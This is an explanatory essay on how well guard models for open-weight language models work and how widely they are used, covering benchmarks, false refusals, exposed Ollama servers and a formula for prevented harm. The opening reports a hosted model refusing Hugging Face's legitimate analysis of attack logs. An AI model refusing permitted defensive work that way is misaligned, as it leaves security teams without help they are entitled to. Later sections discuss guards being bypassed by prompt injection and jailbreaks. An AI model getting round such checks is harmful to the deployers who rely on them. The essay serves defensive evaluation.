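Legitimate operators sometimes want less filtering than a hosted service gives them. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face wanted a language model to analyse the logs and help it understand the attack. In the open letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) says that a commercially hosted model refused the work on safety grounds, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on its own machines. It got its analysis without having to send the logs, or the credentials in them, to another company.

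A log of a real attack contains the attacker's commands, so it can look very like a request for help with one. The hosted service applied a rule that may have suited most of its customers, and Hugging Face had no way to change it. Had Hugging Face put a guard around GLM 5.2, it could have allowed the logs through while still blocking other material. Ng draws a broader lesson, that responsible use matters more than making the tool itself safe, and compares a model to a hammer. (Ng still wants models to refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts.)

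The case is good evidence that control over safeguards can help a defender, but weaker evidence about guard models in particular, because Ng doesn't specify whether a separate filter or the hosted model's own training caused the refusal. The defence also didn't strictly require open weights. A hosting company could relax its rules for security teams whose identity it had checked, though Hugging Face would still have had to send that company its logs and credentials. Attackers benefit from open weights too, since they can run GLM 5.2 privately with no host to refuse them.

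## How much protection guard models give where they are used

A guard protects the bank only if the bank has installed it and it catches most of what the bank wants caught. Many studies have measured how well guards catch harmful text, but there is much less evidence on how many operators run them.

### Meta's own figures

In 2023, Inan and colleagues scored the first Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. Lowering the guard's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a guard that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. For a guard that scores texts at random, the area roughly equals the share of texts in the test that are harmful.

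Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from Meta's own collection and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real people typed into a public chatbot. Meta's collection uses the definition of harm that Llama Guard was trained on, while ToxicChat uses a different one. The sets also differ in difficulty. Nearly half of Meta's prompts were harmful, compared with roughly 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, so random scoring would get about 0.48 on the first and 0.07 on the second. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard still beat the two commercial moderation services that Meta tried, which scored 0.588 and 0.532.

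A deployer can get better results by adapting the guard. On a test set from OpenAI, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories. When Inan and colleagues gave it descriptions of OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each, it scored 0.872, slightly above OpenAI's own moderation service.

In 2024, Meta reported that adding Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3 cut violations by 65% on average across the company's benchmarks. In English, checking both prompts and answers cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled the rate of false refusals. Checking only the answers cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by a quarter. The guard was less effective in some other languages; in Italian, checking both prompts and answers cut violations by 48%.

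Cyberattacks were harder to guard against. Wan and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 reduced the rate at which Llama 3 405B helped with them by 50.4% when it checked both prompts and answers. In that setup it also wrongly blocked 10% of a set of borderline but acceptable requests, compared with 2% when it checked only the answers. Ordinary customers would probably see fewer false refusals, because most of them never ask anything that resembles an attack, but a security company's staff often do.

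### How Llama Guard 4 compares with its rivals

Meta's current guard, Llama Guard 4, has done worse in outside tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 English texts. Llama Guard 4 came twelfth, catching 33% of the harmful texts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard came thirteenth with 25%. The top guard, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, caught 84%.

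Much of this depends on what the test counted as harmful. About 73% of the harmful texts were included because an automated tool rated them toxic. Llama Guard 4 caught just over 80% of the texts about violence and about suicide or self-harm, but only 12% of the profanity. Meta's list of hazards has no category for profanity, so letting it through is consistent with the guard's policy. But the list does include hate speech, and Llama Guard 4 caught only 33% of that.

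The Qwen guard led, but it also flagged about 46% of the harmless texts, compared with 11% for Llama Guard 4, as calculated from the precision and recall that Harsh and colleagues report. Roughly four fifths of the harmless texts were close calls, with toxicity ratings between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the cut-off for harmful. Harsh and colleagues also counted the Qwen guard's third label, "controversial", as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the guard would have caught 47% of the harmful texts and finished tenth.

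Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who had no guard of their own to sell, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. They used only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Qwen's larger guard, with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 was not in the leading group for either requests or answers.

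In that test, Waibl and colleagues simply instructed general-purpose models to classify text, and these did about as well as the best specialised guards but were slower. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds per request, while the Qwen guard took 0.19. An earlier version of the benchmark, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), had found that general-purpose models consistently beat specialised products, and that none of the five specialised products it tested was good enough for high-stakes use.

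A third comparison comes from a team with a rival guard to promote. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, put their own guard first with an average F1 of 84.9. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here out of 100.) Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.8, slightly below the older Llama Guard 3 at 78.1. The team's interest is a reason for caution about first place, but less so about how other developers' guards compare with each other. Two of the three comparisons tested both Llama Guard 4 and the smaller Qwen guard:

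| Measure | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen guard (4 billion parameters) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts caught | 33% | 84% | Harsh and colleagues |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 11% | 46% | Calculated from Harsh and colleagues |
| Average F1 on six test sets | 75.8 | 82.5 | Lek and colleagues |
| Area under the curve on ToxicChat | 0.56 | 0.91 | Lek and colleagues |
| Harmless but alarming requests wrongly flagged | 7% | 24% | Lek and colleagues |

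The alarming requests in the last row are questions such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 is the more lenient guard in both comparisons, which may suit a company that loses customers when it blocks innocent questions. A service for children would probably prefer the Qwen guard and accept the false alarms.

An operator can correct for a guard model's leniency by lowering the threshold. But Llama Guard 4 is still far behind on ToxicChat when measured by the area under the curve, which covers every threshold, so leniency doesn't fully explain its results. Some of that gap may again come from a different definition of harm.

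No common standard exists for evaluating guard models, according to Artificial Analysis, which ran its own comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, a maker of guards. Results can therefore vary widely between tests. Guards in the Qwen family, for example, wrongly flagged none of the harmless texts in one test, about a quarter in another and nearly half in a third. An operator choosing a guard has to test it on material like their own.

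### Getting past a guard that is switched on

The people in most of these tests weren't trying to fool the guard. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that because Llama Guard is itself a language model, it may be susceptible to prompt injection that alters or bypasses its intended use. A year later, Wan and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 405B would run malicious code. Adding Llama Guard 3 cut the model's compliance rate from 1% to zero, but they still expected real attackers to find ways past both the guard and the model.

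Later evaluations support the warning. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), the most accurate of ten guards correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The second figure is rough because there were only 145 new prompts. Young suspects that some of the public prompts were in the guards' training data. If so, good scores on other public tests may also be partly due to memorization.

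Bypassing a guard is a separate problem from guards being optional, because a bypass harms the bank even though it chose a guard, paid for it and left it on. Better guards would help the bank, as would other measures it controls, such as watching for suspicious use and closing accounts. Wan and colleagues recommend monitoring and a sealed-off environment for any code the model runs.

Making a guard stricter so that it catches more attacks also makes it flag more harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues found that every specialised jailbreak detector they tested wrongly flagged more than 25% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, 95.3%, but wrongly flagged 81.9% of these harmless prompts, which is too many for most companies to run a public service.

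### How many operators run a guard

Artificial Analysis says guard models are "already an essential safety layer across AI deployments", but doesn't report how many deployments have one. Better data exist on a narrower group, people who run open models on servers that anyone on the internet can reach.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year for exposed copies of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. They found 152,137 addresses in total and 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone who finds one of these addresses can generally use the model and may be able to install or delete models. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public-facing services across 15 such programs and reported widespread insecure settings.

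Xu and colleagues recorded which models each server had installed, and none of the ten most common was a guard. The tenth made up 1.64% of all entries, so no single guard model can have made up more than that. But they didn't set out to measure guard use, and the scan could miss a guard that an operator ran on another machine or rented as a service.

A guard model in the operator's application might not help much, because a stranger who connects directly to an exposed Ollama server bypasses both.

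The scan also suggests how carefully these operators maintain their servers. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions of Ollama with one of five known security flaws. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of these addresses were running a fixed version. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and some of their operators may have upgraded at another address. Probably few operators who leave a known flaw unfixed have added an optional filter.

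However, the operators found by the scan are the careless ones, or at least a good sample of them. A bank would normally keep its model server behind a firewall, where the scan couldn't reach it. The scan is therefore weak evidence about cooperative deployers, on whom the case for guards depends, and it doesn't show what share of all deployments have a guard.

Delay and expense give deployers a reason to go without a guard. Artificial Analysis describes a guard as "a tax on every request", since it adds both but no feature that a user asked for. Checking answers can be especially awkward, because the service may have to hold back text that it would otherwise show as the model writes it. The expense can be small. Waibl and colleagues put the larger Qwen guard at about 13 cents per thousand requests when it handled them one at a time, and less than half a cent in batches. But they ran it on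 an expensive data-centre processor, and a hobbyist has neither that hardware nor enough traffic to fill a batch.

Software support can also limit which guard a developer uses. The any-guardrail library, which runs different guards through one interface, supports Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, the newer guard needs image-processing software that the library doesn't include.

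### How many harmful answers a guard prevents

Even a guard that works and is switched on prevents nothing if the person it blocks gets the same answer from an unguarded copy. A simple formula brings the three things together. The share of harmful answers that guards prevent is

s × r × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of harmful answers that would pass through guarded deployments, r is the share of those that the guard blocks, and d is the share of blocked people who then succeed with an unguarded copy.

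As an illustration, suppose that open models would give 1,000 harmful answers if nobody ran a guard, that s is 0.8, and that r is 0.5, close to Meta's result for cyberattack requests. Then 800 of the answers pass through guarded deployments, and the guards block 400. If nobody who is blocked succeeds elsewhere, d is 0 and the guards prevent all 400. If nine in ten of those blocked succeed elsewhere, d is 0.9, so 360 of the blocked answers reach people anyway and the guards prevent 40.

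Defenders of guard models are thinking of cases where d is low. A teenager who asks a homework helper about self-harm is unlikely to go and download a model, and a customer who is after somebody else's account details would gain nothing by downloading one. Critics are thinking of someone who wants help with a cyberattack and can run a model alone, so they put d close to 1. Both sides can accept the same formula and accuracy figures.

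A better guard matters much more to the defenders. If r rises from 0.33 to 0.84, the gap between Llama Guard 4 and the smaller Qwen guard in the test by Harsh and colleagues, the number of answers prevented rises from 264 to 672 when d is 0, and from 26 to 67 when d is 0.9.

The share s counts harmful answers, not operators. If a few large services handle most requests and all of them run guards, s could be high even though thousands of hobbyists run none. A survey of how many developers install a guard wouldn't be enough to estimate s without some idea of how much traffic each developer handles. Measuring d would be harder, because the bank has no record of a person giving up on its assistant and running a model at home.

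Real services also face both kinds of people at once. Suppose that of the 400 people blocked in the example, 300 are casual users, 5% of whom succeed elsewhere, and 100 are determined, 90% of whom do. The guards then prevent 285 harmful answers to the first group and 10 to the second, 295 in all. But the formula weights every answer equally, and the 90 answers that determined people obtained anyway could do more damage than the 295 prevented ones would have.
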